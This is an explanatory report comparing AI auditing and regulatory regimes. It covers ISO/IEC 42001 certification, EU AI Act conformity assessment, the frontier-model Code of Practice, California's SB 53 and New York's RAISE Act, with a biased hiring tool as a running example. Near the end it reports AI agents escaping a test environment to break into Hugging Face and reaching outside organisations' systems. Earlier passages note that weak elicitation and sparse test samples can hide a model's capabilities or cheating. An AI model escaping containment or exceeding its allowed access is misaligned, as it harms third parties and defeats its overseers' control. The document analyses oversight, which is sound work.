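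Suppose that a firm has 40 AI systems and that 2 of them break its own rules, perhaps because nobody repeated the bias test after an update. The auditor picks 5 systems at random. The chance that the first offender is among the 35 systems left out is 35/40. If it is, the chance that the second one is also left out is 34/39. The chance of meeting at least one of them is therefore

1 − (35 × 34) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.24

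So the auditor misses both about three times in four. A larger sample helps, but slowly:

| Systems sampled out of 40 | Chance of meeting at least one of the 2 offenders |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 31 | 95% |

Repeated visits also raise the chance of detection. If the auditor looks at five systems at the initial audit and five others at each of two surveillance audits, the sample grows to 15 and the chance to about 62%, provided the same two systems keep breaking the rules. In some of those cases, the auditor would find the violation only after two years.

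Sampling is much more likely to find a problem when it is widespread. If 10 of the 40 systems break the rules, a random sample of five has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling therefore suits a management system audit fairly well, because the audit is meant to check whether procedures generally work, but it is much less suited to finding a single system that treats people badly.

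Auditors don't have to sample at random, and a good one would examine a system that screens job applicants before one that sorts invoices. That could raise the chance well above 24%. However, the calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise the problem from the system's records and that the records haven't been falsified.

At the closing meeting, the auditor must tell the client that the evidence came from a sample and that this leaves some uncertainty. The audit report, which also goes to the client, must contain a similar disclaimer. The client's customers see the certificate, and its template has no such disclaimer.

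### The certifiers' case and the missing outcome data

Certifiers can reasonably argue that they do more than read policies. In stage 2 the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe, and a company with a major nonconformity gets no certificate until it fixes the problem. Surveillance audits then give the company a reason to keep following its procedures after certification. The AI RMF has no equivalent to these checks.

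DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* lists the benefits of certification as better risk management, outside advice on gaps, and greater trust among customers and regulators. Sigman adds a competitive advantage. These benefits are plausible, and a company may well value them enough to pay for an audit. But neither DNV nor Sigman reports measurements of AI systems before and after certification, or compares certified firms with uncertified ones. Both are in the business of selling these audits, so their descriptions of the procedure are more useful than their assurances about its results.

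A researcher could identify certified firms, which is an advantage over studying the AI RMF, but counting them is harder. Global STD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) counts certificates for the information security standard, but the American and British accreditation bodies, ANAB and UKAS, give no such count for ISO/IEC 42001 in their descriptions of the scheme. The scheme is also young, and the certificate KPMG Australia obtained from BSI in November 2024 isn't due for its three-year renewal until late 2027.

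Selection would complicate any comparison between certified and uncertified companies. Tamura and Sigman both point out that companies with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can reuse much of their existing work, such as internal audits and risk assessments. These companies probably find it easier to obtain the AI certificate, and they may have managed their AI systems more carefully before seeking it.

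### The hiring tool under ISO/IEC 42001

Suppose the company behind the hiring tool has 60 people working on it. As an AI producer, the company would have its audit time calculated from a starting figure of 10 auditor days. Its written procedure requires a bias test before each release and an impact ratio of at least 0.80. In stage 2, the auditor sees the test report for version 1, interviews the developer who ran the test and confirms the result of 0.90. The company gets its certificate in January.

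In March the developers break their own procedure by releasing the update without repeating the test, and the live ratio drops to 0.70. At the surveillance audit, which could be as late as the following January, the auditor asks for the records of recent releases and finds no test report for the new version. The auditor records a nonconformity, and the company has to find the cause and correct it. When the company runs the test, it discovers the problem. Certification has worked in this case, but the company may have been using the faulty version on applicants for ten months.

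The outcome depends heavily on the company's written procedure. If it requires a bias test only before the product's first release, the developers have complied. A good auditor might still ask how the company can control the risk of bias without testing updates. But the AIQI Consortium says no widely adopted standards fully address how to keep a model's performance consistent through retraining, so the auditor would have to rely on judgement. A less experienced auditor could read the procedure, see the 0.90 and ask nothing further.

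A rejected applicant could complain to the certifier, which would have to examine whether the management system was working. But she would first need to suspect the tool, learn that its maker held a certificate and find out who issued it.

The certifier could learn of the 0.70 impact ratio sooner under the rule on extra surveillance, which applies because a tool that decides who gets an interview affects people's rights. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the company and its certifier to agree on some extra surveillance, but lets them decide whether to include the impact ratio. If they agreed that the company would count interviews every month and report any ratio below 0.80, the certifier would hear about the 0.70 within weeks.

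## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems: conformity declared by the provider

The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, but the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will be mandatory. From 2 December 2027, anyone who puts a new CV-screening tool on the European market must first show that it meets legal requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most high-risk systems, the provider itself judges whether the system meets these requirements.

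Under the Act, the provider is the company that markets an AI system under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. If it is a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires a third party to assess that product, the AI Act's requirements apply as well. A system can also be high-risk because of how people use it, and Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example under employment.

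Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, object that the product route takes too little account of risks specific to AI. Whether a product needs an outside assessor depends on older safety laws, written mostly with other hazards in mind. An unpredictable model can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules because the product that contains it seems harmless.

A provider can also conclude that a system in an Annex III area is exempt. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions, and meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below are based on the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start.

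| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system does a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves the result of work a person has already finished | Polishing the language of a drafted document |
| It detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human review | Flagging grades that don't fit a teacher's usual pattern |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating documents that a person will then assess |

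The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. The hiring tool therefore doesn't qualify, because it scores applicants from their CVs. The maker of a tool that only translates CVs would have a much stronger case for exemption.

No authority has to approve an exemption. The provider writes down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, registers the system in an EU database and shows the reasoning to any authority that asks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, shortened the database entry, so providers no longer have to include a summary of their grounds or a list of the countries where the system is available. A journalist will still see in the database that a provider claimed its system does a "preparatory task", but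 not the provider's grounds for that claim.

An authority that doubts a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk can evaluate the system, order the provider to comply, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines assess a system as a whole even if the provider has split it into parts. This is meant to stop a company from dividing a CV screener into five "narrow procedural tasks" and claiming an exemption for each.

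### Annex VI: the provider assesses itself

A provider of a high-risk hiring tool follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, reproduces the text, which is only four short paragraphs long and contains three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system covers matters such as testing procedures, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.
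2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It verifies that the design and development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the system's compliance, and must keep the declaration for ten years. It adds the CE marking, the symbol manufacturers use to indicate that a product meets EU rules, and in most cases registers the system in the EU database.

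The provider supplies all the evidence, even though two of the three checks use the word "verifies". The procedure is a self-declaration supported by a documentation review, and the same company writes and reviews the documents.

Annex VI doesn't require the provider to rerun the system during the assessment. But the technical documentation must already contain signed and dated test reports and the metrics the provider used for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider that never tested its hiring tool would have to leave this section empty or invent the results. The procedure is therefore good at showing an honest provider that a test is missing, but it does little to reveal that a test was badly designed or was run on an earlier version of the system.

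### Annex VII: a notified body looks at the system

Annex VII requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Few high-risk systems that fall outside product law will need one.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems outside biometrics, including hiring tools | The provider, under Annex VI |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider chooses between Annex VI and Annex VII |
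| Biometric systems, if those standards and specifications are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body, under Annex VII |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body, with the AI Act's requirements added |

Biometric systems here are those used for remote identification, emotion recognition or sorting people into categories by their physical or behavioural traits. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a system that needs an Annex VII assessment, a public market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead of a notified body. If a standard is published in the Official Journal with a restriction, Annex VII is compulsory only for the restricted part.

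The notified body first assesses the quality management system. It then examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

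The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body assesses that change and also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. These powers go well beyond those of an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, who has no duty to test anything. But like that auditor, a notified body usually works under a contract with the company it assesses. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised this arrangement.

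Product manufacturers face a mixture of the two regimes. The 2026 amendments added an assessment of the quality management system, with periodic audits, to the parts of Annex VII that apply to AI in products. But if a product's own law lets the manufacturer skip the outside assessor by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Machinery is no longer covered by this arrangement, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028.

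### Duties that reach the system in use

The Act requires providers to do more than file a declaration. Before sale, a provider must test its system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold. A provider of hiring software must also look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination, but the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

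High-risk systems must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an investigator can reconstruct what the system did and when. Six months is short for a case of gradual discrimination, since a rejected applicant may not suspect anything until much later.

Article 72 is the most relevant provision for how a system behaves after deployment. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to use them to evaluate whether the system still complies. The provider describes how it will do this in a monitoring plan. The Commission was originally going to impose a template for these plans, but the European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to let providers adapt their monitoring to their organisation. This flexibility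 is reasonable because a hiring tool and an insulin pump need different measurements, but it also gives providers more room to choose measurements that are unlikely to reveal problems.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike a car crash, unlawful discrimination may only become visible after someone compares hundreds of decisions, so the duty to report it depends heavily on the duty to monitor.

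Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products already on sale, can check the provider's claims themselves. They are entitled to full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They can obtain source code if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted the other methods or found them insufficient. General product law lets them inspect premises unannounced and acquire samples under a cover identity. If an equality body can't determine from the documents whether a system broke anti-discrimination law, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

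An authority can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized companies and, since 2026, for somewhat larger "mid-caps".

An authority that uses these powers is verifying compliance, but the Act sets no minimum number of systems that it must test.

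### Authorities and notified bodies

The Act's rules on national authorities and notified bodies began to apply on 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, Parliament and the Council amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, citing the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" among their reasons. They also acknowledged that the national framework for conformity assessment was late.

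Legislators adopted a stopgap for AI in products. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts can also assess the AI in them if a notification procedure has already covered their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Legislators also drew up a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess, with separate entries for text, images, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. The codes are meant to keep a body with expertise only in medical images from approving software that processes text.

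The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will be the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model. It can inspect premises, appoint independent experts and order the company to give access to the system. If a hiring tool runs on another company's language model, a national authority will usually supervise it.

### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

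Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and harmonised standards are supposed to help providers work out what that means. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the cited standard is then presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still rebut this presumption, but it starts at a disadvantage.

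When providers assess their own systems under Annex VI, a standard may be the only source of detailed criteria that they did not write. Where no standards exist, providers of biometric systems must go to a notified body, but providers of hiring tools still assess themselves, with more freedom to decide what the requirements mean.

Standards committees can thus end up deciding how much bias testing is enough, which is partly a political question. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the committees' work more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports. Consumers have had some representation through ANEC, a European consumer organisation that contributed to the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved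 under the AI Act*.

The harmonised standards are far behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed this deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had delivered one standard, and the rest were still in development.

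That standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The October date in Parliament's briefing matches a later step. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

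EN 18286 is a management system standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but it sets compliance with the AI Act as an objective instead of leaving the objectives to the organisation. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the Act. He describes the draft as a home-grown European standard, intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission has not given ISO/IEC 42001 that status.

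The European Commission's standardisation request described this presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself, a range that excludes Article 17. The 2026 amendments, however, refer to a presumption that also covers the provider's obligations, including Article 17, and the standards bodies present EN 18286 in the same way.

EN 18286 has so far changed little for applicants rejected by a hiring tool, although CEN-CENELEC wrote that the standard "changes everything". It helps a company organise its testing, but following it creates no presumption that the tool is accurate or that its data is free of harmful bias. A provider using Annex VI also does not need an outside party to confirm that it follows the standard. A company with a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have had more outside scrutiny of its management system than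 one that has only met the compulsory European requirement.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July, although Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the adoption date. The regulation appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

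Parliament and the Council said they delayed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the old dates would have raised costs without justification. This was a reasonable concern, since a provider would have had to interpret vague requirements alone and might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. But the delay also leaves job applicants without the Act's protection against faulty hiring tools for another 16 months, though ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies.

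Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delayed the requirements.

The amendments also clarified an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

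### What evidence exists before the rules apply

Nobody can yet measure how these rules affect AI systems. Articles 72 and 73 have applied since August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

Spain piloted a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop or test AI under an authority's supervision. Participants, technical advisers and potential supervisory authorities worked together on AESIA's guide to conformity assessment, which uses a smart insulin pump and a biometric attendance system as running examples. The guide shows that companies and officials could turn the legal text into a workable sequence of steps. It isn't binding, and it doesn't report whether any system became safer or fairer.

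Every member state must have at least one sandbox operating, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027. Sandboxes could produce better evidence, particularly if authorities measure a system when it enters and again after customers have used it for a year. Selection effects would remain a problem, since companies that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than average.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, or about 2% to 4% of the system's price. The Commission made these forecasts three years before legislators settled the final text, and they cover companies' costs, not how much harm the rules would prevent.

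### Should providers assess themselves?

The first argument for self-assessment is that there are too few qualified assessors. In the Act's recitals, legislators noted that professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, whereas many Annex III systems pose different kinds of risk, so they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". If every hiring tool, exam grader and credit scorer had to be assessed by a notified body before there were enough competent ones, providers would face either long waits or hurried checks. A poor outside assessment could be worse than an honest self-declaration, because buyers would trust it more.

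Cost is a weaker argument if the Commission's estimate was roughly right. Spending a few per cent of a tool's price to check it doesn't seem excessive when the tool screens thousands of people. The burden could be much heavier for a small company that updates its system often and has to pay for a new assessment each time.

Self-assessment also has ample precedent in EU product law, which has eight assessment procedures, modules A to H, with different degrees of outside involvement. Manufacturers of many toys, radios and other ordinary products assess them and attach the CE marking themselves. The comparison with AI systems is only partly convincing, because a toy usually stays the same after it leaves the factory and its maker can often follow a detailed standard. A hiring tool can change every month, and a rejected applicant has no broken part to point to as evidence of a fault.

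Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for self-declaration include penalties, a way to withdraw products, and little damage if a product fails. The Act provides for the first two, but the third is hard to argue for systems it covers because they are high-risk. The justification for self-declaration under Annex VI therefore depends almost entirely on enforcement after sale.

The fines may not deter a small company much. Suppose that the company behind the hiring tool has a turnover of €5 million. As a small company it faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €150,000, for breaching its main duties. If proper retesting and repairs would cost €20,000, the maximum fine alone makes them worthwhile only if the chance of incurring it is at least

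20,000 / 150,000 ≈ 13%

An authority with a handful of technical staff and thousands of systems to watch may fall far short of that. The company could also lose sales and customers' trust if the authority withdrew the tool. That may worry the company more than the fine, but this risk also depends on someone checking the tool.

The Commission can amend the Act to extend all or part of Annex VII's assessment by notified bodies to hiring tools and other Annex III systems, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well self-assessment prevents harm, it would need authorities to test a random sample of self-declared systems, because testing only those that attract complaints would not show how many of the others fail.

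### The hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose the company first sells its tool in January 2028. It tests version 1, finds an impact ratio of 0.90 and puts the result in the technical documentation. It works through Annex VI, signs the declaration and registers the tool. No outsider has examined anything, but the declaration is accurate.

In March the provider releases the update that lowers the ratio to 0.70 in use. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". An update counts as one if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the tool's intended purpose. The developers can't know whether the update affects compliance until they measure its effects. If they assume it makes no difference, they will keep the old declaration and leave the 0.90 figure on file.

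The company's next chance to notice the change is through its monitoring plan. If it arranged for employers to send it monthly counts of the men and women selected, it will see the drop within weeks. If the tool no longer meets the requirements, the company must correct, withdraw or disable it. If the company finds that the tool has probably led to unlawful discrimination, it must also report a serious incident. A plan that tracks only crashes and customer complaints would miss the change, because employers don't usually complain about applicants the tool didn't select.

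Comparing men and women needs no special permission under the Act. Checking for bias by ethnic origin is harder, because data protection law treats ethnicity as especially sensitive. The Act lets providers process such data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. Privacy law would therefore be a weak excuse for a company that didn't check.

A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and complain to the market surveillance authority. The explanation won't include the impact ratio, but the authority could obtain the logs, demand the test data or run matched CVs through the tool's current version. That would reveal the difference between 0.90 and 0.70 without relying on the company's account.

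If the company had started selling the same tool in November 2027 instead, the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant change in the tool's design, and the company would be the first to decide whether the March update was such a change.

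## Frontier AI developers: published safety frameworks and who checks them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them write and publish a safety framework, which specifies the safeguards that certain test results trigger. For example, a developer might promise not to release a new model that tests show is good at hacking until it has added filters that block hacking requests.

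These frameworks deal with rarer and larger harms than a biased hiring shortlist, including biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that escape human control. An employer can count who gets an interview each month and correct the tool, but a weak safeguard needs to be found before someone uses the model to engineer a pandemic. Most checking therefore has to rely on tests before release, which the developer usually runs.

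A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with versions dated between April and September 2025. It lists none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### From a test result to a safeguard

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote an example framework that any developer may copy. The framework covers how a developer identifies risks and sorts them into tiers, how it tests a model, what safeguards it applies and how it monitors the model after release.

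Suppose a developer's hacking tier requires added filters and monitoring before release for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer tests a model with basic tools and one hour per task. The model solves 42, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. An outside tester then gives the same model better tools and ten hours per task, and it solves 57.

Both results are correct. Testers call getting a model to perform as well as it can "elicitation." If a framework doesn't specify how thorough elicitation must be, a developer can get test results below its own limit without falsifying anything, and perhaps without noticing.

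A reviewer also has to decide whether to question the developer's limit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough for the risk. A developer that set its limit at 95 tasks could pass every compliance review and still release a dangerous model.

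### Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations of computation. Providers must assess and reduce the risks of these models. Until harmonised standards are available, they can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

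*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to have a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation and add a safety margin. With a margin of 10 tasks, the developer in the example would have had to treat its result of 42 as above the limit. But the signatory chooses the limit and the margin, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

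The signatory then explains this decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the results of all relevant tests, a description of how the developer elicited them, and the conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour directly.

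Five is a small number. If a model cheated in 5% of its test runs, the chance that five random samples would include at least one case of cheating is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With 100 samples it would be over 99%. The AI Office can ask for more, but officials will only know to ask if they already suspect something.

The Code handles updates better than the other schemes covered so far. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its argument that the model is safe, it must redo the full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Under a rule like this, the company behind the hiring tool couldn't have kept relying on 0.90 after an update that it knew might affect bias. However, the company would still have decided for itself whether the update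 mattered.

### Outside evaluators and their exemptions

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model. The Code defines independence more strictly than ISO/IEC does, excluding anyone who depends on the developer financially. The developer must give evaluators suitable access and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. Access can include a version of the model with few or no safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do and not just what it refuses to do.

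A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exemptions are understandable, but the developer itself decides whether it qualifies.

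After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This could be one of the most useful parts of the Code, because a developer that can't suppress a bad result has more reason to look for it first.

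The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, with sensitive material removed, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A journalist could therefore read that a model "did not reach the hacking tier" without learning whether it solved 12 tasks or 49.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

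Until August 2026 the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to a new model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to its models.

On 2 August the AI Office gained powers to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the main high-risk duties. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on 10 August, sets out how providers must grant access and how the Commission selects independent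 experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that evaluations can extend to source code.

According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission plans in most cases to start with technical dialogues with companies, its "first tool of choice", and to use these formal powers only when dialogue isn't enough.

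Two incidents soon tested this approach. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext.

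The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

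OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed as a result.

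The Act may not cover what happened, because its exemption for research and testing before release could include escapes from a test environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this problem. Signatories of the Code have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is only a way of complying with the Act, so it would be a weak basis for a fine if the Act doesn't apply.

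Three civil society groups point out in an open letter, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. So far the Commission has mostly collected documents, a reasonable first step that still leaves it relying on what the companies write.

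Staffing may limit how closely the AI Office can check companies. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic risk obligations. So 38 people might be able to examine a few models closely each year, but hardly every update.

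### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a voluntary promise becomes legally binding once a developer writes it into its framework. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the act also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

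The act sets no limits of its own and gives no outsider the right to test a model. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but it doesn't have to hire any. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

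Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the ambitious safety claims of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, but lost the means of verifying them. SB 53 does have civil penalties, which they wrongly count among the losses. But as they say, it has no equivalent of SB 1047's third-party safety assessment, which matters more than penalties for finding out whether a developer's claims are true.

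New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a model similar to California's. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish annual reports. These assessments go beyond California's requirements, but their value will depend on what developers let the office see.

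| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Summaries of its framework and Model Reports, where necessary | Its framework and a report on each new frontier model | Its safety protocol |
| What an outsider may inspect | The AI Office gets full reports and can demand access to the model; external evaluators test it, with exemptions | The state receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, but has no routine right to test the model | A state office receives incident reports and assesses developers |
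| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. A Californian fine of $1 million would be about 0.01% of that turnover, so the bad publicity would probably harm the developer more than the fine.

Reporting duties also depend on the developer noticing that something went wrong, so a 15-day deadline doesn't help much if it starts only when the developer finds out. In the Hugging Face case, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that its agent had carried out more than 17,000 "attacker actions" while the company was unaware of the escape. Their letter, which draws on press reports, states that OpenAI identified its agent as responsible only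 after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it can run them safely. They cited consumer protection and data privacy laws, and California's attorney general didn't sign. The letter therefore doesn't enforce SB 53, but it may produce evidence that a published framework would not.

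OpenAI has since asked California for stricter rules, including mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and quotes an executive who thinks the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, but the proposal would address a real gap in either case, since the harm here came from a test rather than a released product.

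### Scoring companies against their White House commitments

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public disclosures showed they had kept these commitments. The average score was just over half, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

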